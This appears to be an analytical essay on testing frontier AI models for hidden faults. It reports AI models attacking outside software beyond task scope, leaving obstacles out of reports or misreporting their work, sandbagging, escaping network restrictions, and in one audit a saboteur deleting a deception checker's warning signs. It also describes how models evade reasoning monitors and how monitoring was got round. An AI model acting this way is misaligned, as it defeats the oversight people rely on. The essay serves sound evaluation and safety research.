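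OpenAI built the tests of warnings and blocked commands after Astra had finished training. Astra never tried to get around a blocked command but ignored the spirit of a warning in nearly a fifth of runs, so its perfect score on one test of obedience was a poor guide to its score on a fairly similar one. In the office tests, telling Sol when to ask for approval removed more than half of its failures without any retraining.

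Outsiders can't verify many of these figures. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) quotes two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, who complained that the card didn't give the number of questions in an internal hallucination test. OpenAI has since corrected the card, including Astra's medical scores, which had come from a misconfigured test.

### The opposite ranking in British tests

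The UK AI Security Institute reported on 28 September 2026 that, in simulations, Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on open-source software projects more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Many other programs depend on code from such projects. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* gives rates of 29.2% for Astra and 6.3% for Sol. GPT-5.5 made no such attacks in a smaller set of runs.

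The Institute's test differed from OpenAI's decoy test in several ways.

| | OpenAI's decoy test | AISI's simulation |
|---|---|---|
| What the model should leave alone | A planted service close to its assigned target | Software projects belonging to outsiders |
| What the instructions ruled out | The model had to infer that the decoy was off limits | The main version did not mention the internet, which seemed to be on by accident |
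| What responded to the model's commands | A planted service with a security flaw | Other language models, which made up every response |
| What counted as a failure | Mounting a substantial attack | Completing an attack |
| Events behind the test | The Hugging Face break-in | Earlier cases of models attacking real open-source projects |

Both tests left out some safeguards that customers' versions have. OpenAI ran its test without cybersecurity safeguards, and The Next Web reported that the Institute tested a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cybersecurity filters switched off.

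The two rankings are compatible. Completing an attack takes skill as well as willingness, and Astra is a much better hacker, so some of the rise from 6.3% to 29.2% may reflect greater ability. The targets also differed. Taking a flag from the wrong place is a familiar kind of cheating, which OpenAI had penalised during training. Attacking a stranger's software project over the internet is less similar to that cheating, so the effect of the penalties may not have carried over. This is a guess, since nobody has run both tests on versions of Astra trained with and without those penalties.

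Clearer instructions greatly reduced the number of attacks. OpenAI's card included early results from the Institute, which found attacks in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions left the internet out and in 2 of 500 when they excluded it more explicitly. The 12% is well below the 29.2% published later, which may come from a later set of runs, since the Institute was still running experiments when the card appeared.

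Astra had usually considered the limits before it broke them. In a subset of runs chosen because attacks were more likely, its reasoning mentioned the scope of the task every time. The Institute also found that Astra often tried to ask the user for permission, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automatic replies.

Of the three ways for a harm to survive, passing through fits this result best. OpenAI's decoys tested for one kind of overreach, and another kind remained in the model. Showing displacement would require evidence that training against the first kind caused the second. Comparing Sol with Astra can't provide that evidence, because the two differ in everything from their pretraining data onwards. The fault was also no longer hidden by launch, since OpenAI knew the Institute's early results. It published them and relied partly on monitoring and other safeguards to contain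 the remaining overreach.

### Did Astra recognise the tests?

*OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a LessWrong post, questions the decoy result because Astra may have recognised that it was being tested. Its author cannot rule out that Astra is faking good behaviour.

Astra's written reasoning offers some evidence against this. When it mentioned being tested in the decoy exercises, it mostly considered whether the assigned problem was impossible on purpose. Sol's reasoning also discussed how the decoys might have been set up, yet Sol attacked them in more than half of its runs, so reasoning about a possible trap evidently wasn't enough to make a model behave well.

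In the simulation of employees' coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of runs, and Sol's did in 2.8%. When OpenAI excluded every case in which either model had shown this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, compared with 53% fewer across all tasks. The models' written awareness of being evaluated therefore doesn't explain the improvement in that test.

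Awareness that a model doesn't write down could still explain it, and Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessors'. Financial Express reports that when OpenAI asked models to change their written reasoning in specified ways, Astra complied in 60.9% of cases for reasoning of moderate length, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. In some tests, Astra wrote much less once it knew a monitor was reading.

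OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not train Astra to write more innocent-looking reasoning, at least not by grading the reasoning directly. Astra's ability to write such reasoning grew during reinforcement learning, along with its ability to do tasks without writing any reasoning. If OpenAI is right, training can hide a model's visible faults without rewarding concealment, because the model can keep the same faults and stop writing down the thoughts that revealed them.

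Apollo was the most cautious about the results. It had three days for its tests, and found that Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples at very high effort and 50.6% at maximum effort. It concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment. OpenAI accepts part of this argument, since in its card it likens tests in which a model reasons about its graders to tests the model has already seen in training.

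### The model that OpenAI withheld

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but dropped the plan in late September. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI's safety staff had found that the model sometimes carried on with a project without asking for permission, or used outside tools when this was unsafe. They also found that it failed to tell users accurately what it had and hadn't done. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor.

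The model had become less "lazy", OpenAI's word for giving up when a task becomes difficult. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between making a model persistent and keeping it within its limits.

Training can easily produce this trade-off. Suppose an agent has to book a venue and finds that any payment over £500 needs a manager's approval. It can stop and ask, or split the payment into two to stay under the limit. A grader that counts finished bookings would score splitting the payment higher. Using that grader to train against laziness would teach the model to get around a broken web page, which the developer wants, but also to get around the spending limit. A better grader would have to distinguish technical faults from limits the agent should respect.

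If something like this happened to GPT-6.1 Astra, its overreach was a rewarded harm, but OpenAI hadn't found the cause when it withheld the model. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the company planned to investigate while continuing to refine the same underlying model. A developer who retrains before finding the cause can see the test scores recover without knowing why they fell.

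In a separate incident at about the same time, on 20 September, a research model in training got around its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Monitoring alerted staff after 15 minutes, and they stopped the run about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then paused training and other work with its most capable models. OpenAI says the model involved was not GPT-6.1 Astra, so the incident is not evidence about why Astra overreached.

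The decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that OpenAI's process had improved since GPT-4o. In April 2025 the company had favourable numbers and a vague warning, and went ahead with the launch. In May it promised to treat faults such as deception as reasons to stop a launch. Sixteen months later it found deception in a model that was better at finishing its work, and gave up a planned launch in a highly competitive market before the public encountered the problem.

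The 2026 decision was easier, however. Staff had test results, while the testers in 2025 had only an impression, and OpenAI was under intense scrutiny after the break-in. OpenAI also went ahead with other models of the same generation. It released GPT-6.1 Sol, a lighter model, and in October published a system card for another, GPT-6.1 Terra.

### What changed in GPT-6.2 Astra

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that training resumed after OpenAI cut off the models' internet access, and that GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November. In between, OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised security model, and claimed to be "advancing the frontier of aligned cybersecurity agents", according to the listing on its *Safety* page. Staying within scope is especially important for such a model because its ordinary work is breaking into systems,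 which is a crime without permission.

Mowshowitz quotes the new system card's main findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. GPT-6.2 Astra and its lighter companion, GPT-6.2 Sol, scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, particularly tests of long tasks with tools. They were more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports and, at first, resisted jailbreaks less well. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more evaluation awareness and was better at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests.

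On this evidence, OpenAI brought overreach back to roughly the level of GPT-6 Astra while making the model more capable. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports a 5.2-point gain on a test of multi-step professional work. This is a success if the alignment scores still measure what they did in September.

Mowshowitz expects tests to become more misleading as models improve, so he takes similar scores as a sign that OpenAI is losing ground. This is plausible given the rise in evaluation awareness, but scores could also stay flat because a developer had not been training its models to pass the tests. Heavy fitting to familiar tests should have raised the scores. Flat scores are weak evidence of this where GPT-6 Astra had already scored close to perfect, because there was little room for a rise.

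The omitted obstacles look more like one reporting problem replacing another. GPT-6.1 Astra gave inaccurate accounts of its work, and the next public version tended to leave out what had gone wrong. An omission is harder to catch than a false statement because the reader has to know what is missing. This is roughly what OpenAI would have found if it had penalised false reports and the model had learned to say less.

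There are at least two other explanations. Retraining may have removed most of the deception and left the part that was hardest to detect, as some of the fixes for insecure code did. Or the omissions may be a side effect of brevity, since OpenAI says both models now produce better results with less output, and a shorter report has less room for bad news. Running the test for omissions on GPT-6.1 Astra would help separate these explanations. If that model omitted obstacles less often than its successor, displacement would become more likely. If it omitted them more often, retraining had reduced the fault. The comparisons Mowshowitz quotes are with GPT-6 Astra instead. OpenAI's measurements have made the fault visible, and the company is investigating the cause, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026).

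OpenAI dealt with the weaker resistance to jailbreaks by making both models refuse more high-risk requests. This partly solved the problem, but Infobae reports that it also made them less useful than GPT-6 Astra for legitimate security work. A model that refuses more will resist more jailbreaks even if it is no better at recognising disguised harmful requests, so outsiders can learn little from the change about why resistance fell.

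Outside testers again disagreed with some of the company's measurements. OpenAI found that scores on some of its biological tests had fallen slightly. Sequitur Research found large improvements, and SecureBio found mixed results. Mowshowitz suspects that the model recognised some of the tests and did less than its best. The tests may also have measured different skills.

Inaccurate reports matter more as models take on more of the work of building their successors. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that meets the company's High threshold for AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to help develop better AI. Its card describes how such a model could give researchers misleading accounts of experiments, which might survive review and weaken the safety measures for later models. A model that habitually left obstacles out of its reports could have the same effect without any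 intention to deceive. OpenAI has built a central system called Control Room that tracks its models' work and can stop it. Such a system is well suited to catching an agent that breaks into a server, but an incomplete report of a failed experiment is harder to detect because it looks much like routine work.

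## How can developers find out what their tests miss?

OpenAI had a test for whether models leave obstacles out of their reports, so it knew that GPT-6.2 Astra did. Developers need other methods to find faults that no test covers or that training has hidden from existing tests. They can keep some tests away from the people who design training, estimate how many faults remain, practise finding faults planted in models, search for the kinds of request that cause problems, and let outsiders examine their models.

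### Keeping a test sealed

A held-out test, meaning one that had no influence on training, mainly guards against displacement. It has a better chance of finding a fault that training has hidden, as the Petri audit did for deception in the study by Chen and colleagues. It doesn't help with harms nobody has thought of, because somebody has to write the test.

Since people who have read the questions may design training around them, a separate group should write the test, run it, and tell the developers as little as possible, ideally only whether the model passed. Even this gives something away. A developer who gets *k* answers of pass or fail, and uses each to decide what to try next, could have ended up testing any of 2<sup>*k*</sup> − 1 models, some of which might pass by luck. On a test with *n* independent scenarios, the true failure rate will, with 95% confidence, exceed the measured one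 by no more than

√[(ln(2<sup>*k*</sup> − 1) + ln 20) / 2*n*]

| Times the test has been used (*k*) | Margin with 1,000 scenarios | Margin with 10,000 scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9 points | 1.2 points |
| 10 | 7.0 points | 2.2 points |
| 100 | 19.0 points | 6.0 points |

These are worst cases, and ordinary reuse usually does less damage, as the image tests showed. But test results with a margin of seven points guarantee very little about a fault that appears in 1% of runs.

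A targeted fix uses up a test much faster. Suppose a sealed test shows that an agent leaves failed steps out of its reports. Engineers read the 30 worst reports, notice that most are about moving databases, and write 2,000 training examples of honest reports on that task. The agent now passes, but it may have become honest only about moving databases, and the old test can't show whether it did because the engineers built the fix from its questions. They need a new test of the same fault, written by people who haven't seen the fix. A developer who expects several rounds of failure and repair therefore needs several tests for each fault. A general remedy, such as OpenAI's penalties for cheating on other tasks, uses up less of the test because it doesn't draw on particular test questions.

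Companies' disclosures about this cover particular tests and tools, such as OpenAI's test of blocked commands. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic says it doesn't train against the system that monitors its reinforcement learning. They also describe a configuration error at Anthropic that made rewards depend partly on the model's private reasoning in 8% of training episodes. So a company needs to check that its training follows its own rules. Outsiders could judge a sealed test better if the company said who had seen the questions, how many models had taken it, and what staff changed after each failure.

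### Estimating the faults that nobody has seen

A model that passes 1,000 trials without a failure may still fail quite often in use. If its failure rate is *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this to 5% gives a 95% upper limit on the rate:

*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup> ≈ 3/*n*

For 1,000 trials without a failure, the limit is about 0.3%. If people then use the model 10 million times in situations like those tested, a failure rate at that limit would mean about 30,000 failures. Lowering the limit to one failure in 10 million uses would take about 30 million trials without a failure.

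A test of this size can easily miss a real problem. Sharma and colleagues found severe cases of distorted belief in 0.076% of Claude's conversations, and a random sample of 1,000 conversations would have had a 47% chance of containing none. The formula also counts only failures that the graders recognise, so if they accept a wrong legal deadline every time, the model has a perfect record. Testing 1,000 rewordings of one scenario also provides much weaker evidence than testing 1,000 different scenarios.

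Developers can estimate the number of unseen faults with a method that ecologists use to count fish. Two teams search the same model separately. The first finds 40 faults and the second finds 30, with 12 in common. The second team has found 12 of the first team's 40, or 30%. If it also finds 30% of all faults, its own 30 must be 30% of the total:

total = (40 × 30) / 12 = 100

Together the teams have found 58 different faults out of an estimated 100, so about 42 remain unseen. Because the teams found only 12 faults in common, the estimated total is uncertain by about 30 either way from chance alone.

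Shared blind spots make the estimate too low. If the model had another 100 faults that neither team could recognise, the teams' findings would not change. The estimate would still be 100, but 142 faults would be unseen. If the teams divide the work between them, their findings overlap less and the estimate is too high. A developer could look for shared blind spots by changing the teams. If the estimate rises sharply when nurses replace one of two teams of engineers, the engineers were probably missing the same things.

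This is one of the few methods that address harms that go unnoticed, but it gives only the number of unseen faults. The 42 unseen faults could be spelling mistakes or dangerous medical advice.

### Forecasting rare failures

Counting failures can hide how likely a model is to fail on a given request. A model that refuses a dangerous request once might refuse it every time, or might comply once in 10,000 attempts. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured the probability of compliance for each request. They sampled many answers or, with less computation, calculated how likely the model was to produce a particular harmful sentence.

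They found that the riskiest request's chance of getting a harmful answer rises in a regular way as the number of requests increases. Each time the number of requests goes up tenfold, the logarithm of that probability shrinks in size by roughly the same factor. For example, suppose the riskiest of 100 requests gets a harmful answer once in a million attempts (10<sup>−6</sup>), and the riskiest of 1,000 gets one once in 10,000 (10<sup>−4</sup>). The exponent has shrunk by a third. If it shrinks by a third each time, the riskiest of 10,000 requests will get a harmful answer about once in 460 attempts, and the riskiest of 100,000 about once in 60. A developer who has not yet seen a harmful answer can therefore expect that a larger set of requests will include one that gets harmful answers fairly often.

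Jones and colleagues tried this on Claude models with requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. Even with that wide margin, a forecast can help a developer decide whether a danger needs attention before release. In their main comparison, the method underestimated the highest risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

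The forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in requests and assumed that later requests would be like the earlier ones, but real attackers change their approach when an attempt fails. The method also needs a grader that can detect the harm, so it helps with known harms that are too rare for an ordinary test, but not with harms that nobody has defined.

### Audits of models with planted faults

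When an audit finds nothing, its value depends on whether the auditors would have noticed a fault. Researchers can measure this by planting a fault in a model and seeing whether people can find it without being told what it is. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and other researchers at Anthropic trained a model to exploit systematic errors in reward models and conceal that it did so. Three of the four human teams that investigated it found the hidden objective (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026).

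A human team can play such a game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), Bricken, Wang and colleagues therefore gave the same model to AI agents.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues tested a light version of the audit that Anthropic runs before it releases a model. They trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and added two harmless ones. One saboteur, asked to repair a crashing program that checked for deceptive AI behaviour, deleted the program's list of warning signs and reported that the program was fixed. An auditing agent generated about 2,100 test conversations. A researcher who reviews such results in real audits had two hours to study them, and he correctly identified which of the five models were saboteurs.

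The agent's summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had correctly flagged individual conversations with the other two, but averaging over thousands of conversations hid that evidence until the researcher read the ones with the worst scores. This was a fairly easy test, because nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide, and some stated their plans openly. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder test with five models, some trained to conceal their abilities. The auditors could not reliably tell which models were sandbagging.

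*AuditBench* allows more systematic comparisons. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues chose 14 behaviours, such as inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They taught each behaviour to some models with example conversations and to others with documents describing it. They then trained the models not to confess, either by having them imitate evasive answers or by also penalising confessions. These combinations produced 56 models. An AI investigator running on Claude Haiku 4.5 talked to each model, usually with one extra tool, and then made ten guesses about its trained behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

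| Investigator's tools | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and the results of Petri audits | 30.9% |
| Chat and a change to the model's internal activity meant to make it honest | 22.3% |
| Chat and a helper that writes the openings of the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Chat and a helper that gets the model to write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Chat and a helper that gets the model to continue plain text | 58.0% |

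In the three best set-ups, a second AI model wrote many varied prompts. Without the second model, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat, partly because the investigator seldom used them well. The change meant to make models honest led them to claim faults they didn't have, so the investigator followed false leads.

How a model had learned its fault mattered as much as the choice of tool. Averaged over all tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models that had learned from documents and imitated evasive answers, but in 22.2% on models that had learned from example conversations and been penalised for confessing. On the second group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues produced this concealment on purpose, but a developer could produce it by accident by penalising a model for admitting its mistakes.

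These success rates probably overstate how well the investigator would do in practice. It knew there was something to find, it had ten guesses, and the main score did not count false alarms about healthy models. But a stronger investigator might do better. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic's automated alignment tests failed to detect severe misalignment in "Hacker-Opus", a reward-seeking model that was very willing to join a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack.

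### What a model's internal activity can add

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model from the original audit. They trained it on documents claiming that reward models favour 52 odd habits, such as recommending films or writing "31.0 days". The model began to show these habits, including some that the researchers had left out of its later training. After further training not to confess, it still had the habits but revealed almost nothing when questioned.

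The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into patterns that tend to respond to particular subjects. One pattern was active whenever the model added a film recommendation, a needless decimal or several of the other favoured touches. This suggests the habits had a common cause, which would be hard to guess from the answers alone. Auditors might not have understood the clue, though, because in the original model the same pattern responded mainly to technical and scientific text.

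Internal tools have a weaker record in *AuditBench*. On the easiest group of models to audit, they raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On the models penalised for confessing, they made the investigator slightly worse. One internal tool helped the investigator find a hidden bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs instead of 1, but with two of the prompt-writing helpers it found the bias in 15. For now, internal evidence is most useful because it is a different kind of evidence, which may survive training that changes what a model says.

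That is also the reason to keep it out of training. In the rebuilt model, training had penalised the confessions but not the internal pattern, so the pattern still revealed the habits. If the researchers had also penalised the pattern, then finding no sign of it could have meant, as Yudkowsky warned, either that the habits were gone or that the tool could no longer detect them. Developers who train on some internal measures, as Nanda suggests, would have to check that this doesn't make the measures they keep out of training less reliable.

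### Searching by kind of request

Some faults, like the poisoned fish recipes, appear only under conditions that no tester would think to try. *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* (Rahn, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated search for such conditions. The search starts with a written principle, such as "The assistant should not be sexist." One model proposes a category of requests, for example requests in Chinese that ask about family roles. A second model writes realistic requests in that category, the model under test answers them, and a third scores how badly the answers break the principle. A filter screens for requests that openly ask for bad behaviour. The search then moves towards categories with worse scores.

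Rahn and colleagues tested seven models on 12 principles. Their two search methods always found categories of requests that drew worse responses than random sampling did with the same number of requests. When asked to predict the future of technology, one model produced a prediction that AI would rule humanity. This prediction was far more likely when the request was in Chinese and asked for an ordered list. Another model produced sexist jokes when asked for funny course names for a women's graduation party.

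Testing by category can find rare failures that random testing misses. If one request in 10,000 belongs to a category in which half of the system's answers are harmful, a random test of 10,000 requests has a 61% chance of containing no harmful answer. A tester who tries that category will probably see one within two or three requests.

The search can therefore find harms that escape testing because they occur only in an unlikely combination of circumstances, and faults that retraining has confined to such circumstances. But someone still has to write the principle, and the scoring model has to detect violations of it. If the model rates flattery as acceptable, the search will steer away from flattery. The method also scores one answer at a time, so it would miss the biases that Betley and colleagues found by changing a company's name.

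### Watching models at work

Companies already use AI monitors to read large amounts of their models' work. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic used known reward hacks to test the monitors on its reinforcement learning. The monitors reliably caught about 90% of them. In one hack they missed, a model stated a wrong answer so confidently that an AI grader accepted it. When a model could read the monitor's reasoning and rewrite its hack, about 40% of the hacks it tried fell below the severity threshold. Anthropic considers that test unrealistically hard.

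Monitoring also has to cover the activity where problems occur. OpenAI reported that less than 0.1% of traffic escaped its monitoring, but the monitors that read models' reasoning did not cover the security tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. Records of what agents did can also be incomplete or false. Investigators of that attack estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the records, and found that agents had used techniques for falsifying the record of their commands in about 7% of the transcripts reviewed.

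Incident reports can reveal harms that monitors miss, as users' complaints did with GPT-4o's flattery. They are also one of the few ways to learn about harm to people who don't use the system. If someone uses it to make a sexual picture of a female colleague, she needs a way to complain without opening an account, and someone at the company has to trace the picture back to the model. But nobody reports a false answer that everyone believes, and users' ratings don't reveal such answers either.

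To detect harms that develop slowly, researchers need to follow people for years. They could randomly assign students to a version of an assistant that answers immediately or one that first asks them to attempt the problem, then test the students' reasoning two years later. Detecting a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation would take about 3,100 students if nobody dropped out. The result would come too late to change either version, but it could guide the design of later ones.

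### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators can look for faults that a company's staff have missed or would prefer not to publish. In June and July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own alignment tests on the other's public models. Anthropic said it learned about limitations in its own models from OpenAI's results.

Charnock and colleagues propose going much further by having evaluators work inside a company with roughly the same access as its own safety researchers. The evaluators would examine how the company monitors its AI agents, what restricts those agents, and whether its models are aligned. The assessments would run continuously, with detailed public reports at least every three months. The company could remove sensitive information from a report but could not remove a finding merely because it was embarrassing. Serious problems would go to the company's board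 or another oversight body.

During a visit to Anthropic, METR's evaluator used such access to find that changing a single setting could make an agent's work look as if it came from a different program, which largely removed it from monitoring. The monitors also missed work that one agent had passed on to another. METR said the first flaw would have been very hard to see without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems.

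Giving evaluators access during training could also help with displacement. A bad tendency may appear partway through training and then disappear from view, and evaluators can't tell from the finished model whether training removed it or hid it. If they could test saved checkpoints, they would at least see the signs of the tendency rise and fall, and could examine what the model was training on when they disappeared. In OpenAI's o3 model, for example, written signs of evaluation awareness rose from 2% to over 20% during one stage of reinforcement learning.

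In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators on an ongoing basis, and Sam Altman made a similar commitment for OpenAI. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support. In November OpenAI reached an agreement with four outside firms. These arrangements are voluntary, so a company that dislikes what evaluators find may be able to narrow their access.

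The work also takes time and money. During the Hugging Face investigation, the site visit took six days instead of the planned two, and the AI-assisted analysis cost about $400,000. Charnock and colleagues add that few organisations are qualified to do this work, and that companies fear losing trade secrets. The researchers suggest restricting what evaluators can take away and making them wait before they join a competitor.

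### When every check has the same weakness

Some alignment researchers object that a large collection of checks may be much weaker than it looks, because the checks share errors, as two tests by the same team might. Even a partial overlap can let many more dangerous models through. If three checks each miss 10% of dangerous models and their errors are unrelated, only one dangerous model in 1,000 gets past all three. But if 5% of dangerous models exploit an assumption common to all the checks, at least 5% get past all three, which is at least 50 times as many. Adding ten more checks based on the same assumption would not catch those models.

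The assumption may be hard to notice. Ten research papers might all conclude that a model is safe, and all rely on the theory that its assistant character determines its behaviour. If that theory is wrong, all ten could be wrong. The researchers who make this objection expect the problem to grow as AI agents take over more safety research. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes because they have had the same training, and they may produce more evidence than people can examine carefully.

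Developers can measure some of this overlap by running several checks on the same planted faults. In *AuditBench*, the investigator identified a model's excessive deference to users in 17 of 64 runs with ordinary chat and in 41 with Petri results. For a model that withheld information to protect animals, chat did better, with 60 successes to 37. The two methods therefore have partly different weaknesses, which is mildly encouraging because a developer would gain from using both. However, researchers can plant only faults they have thought of, so such experiments may overestimate how well the checks cover other faults.

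Developers learn more about what their tests miss by using different kinds of checks than by adding more of the same kind. A second set of test questions written by the same team adds less than studying real users, examining the model's internal activity, or having people from another profession audit the model.

### The price of waiting

More checking usually delays release. A delay risks losing customers to a less careful rival, keeps a useful product from people, and postpones what the developer would learn from real use. GPT-4o's flattery, for example, came to light through real use.

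Some checks take little time. Evaluators can test checkpoints while training continues, and forecasting and searching by category both take far fewer requests than a full release would produce. A developer can also release a model to a small share of users first. If a full release would cause a harm 1,000 times a day, a release to 1% of users would cause it about ten times a day, though someone would still have to recognise those cases.

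Checking too little can also cause delays. OpenAI said the Hugging Face incident had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", so a few weeks of earlier scrutiny might have saved the company time. The risk of delay gives companies a reason to look for sudden failures that they would have to stop and repair, but much less reason to look for slow harms or harms to outsiders, which rarely interrupt their work.
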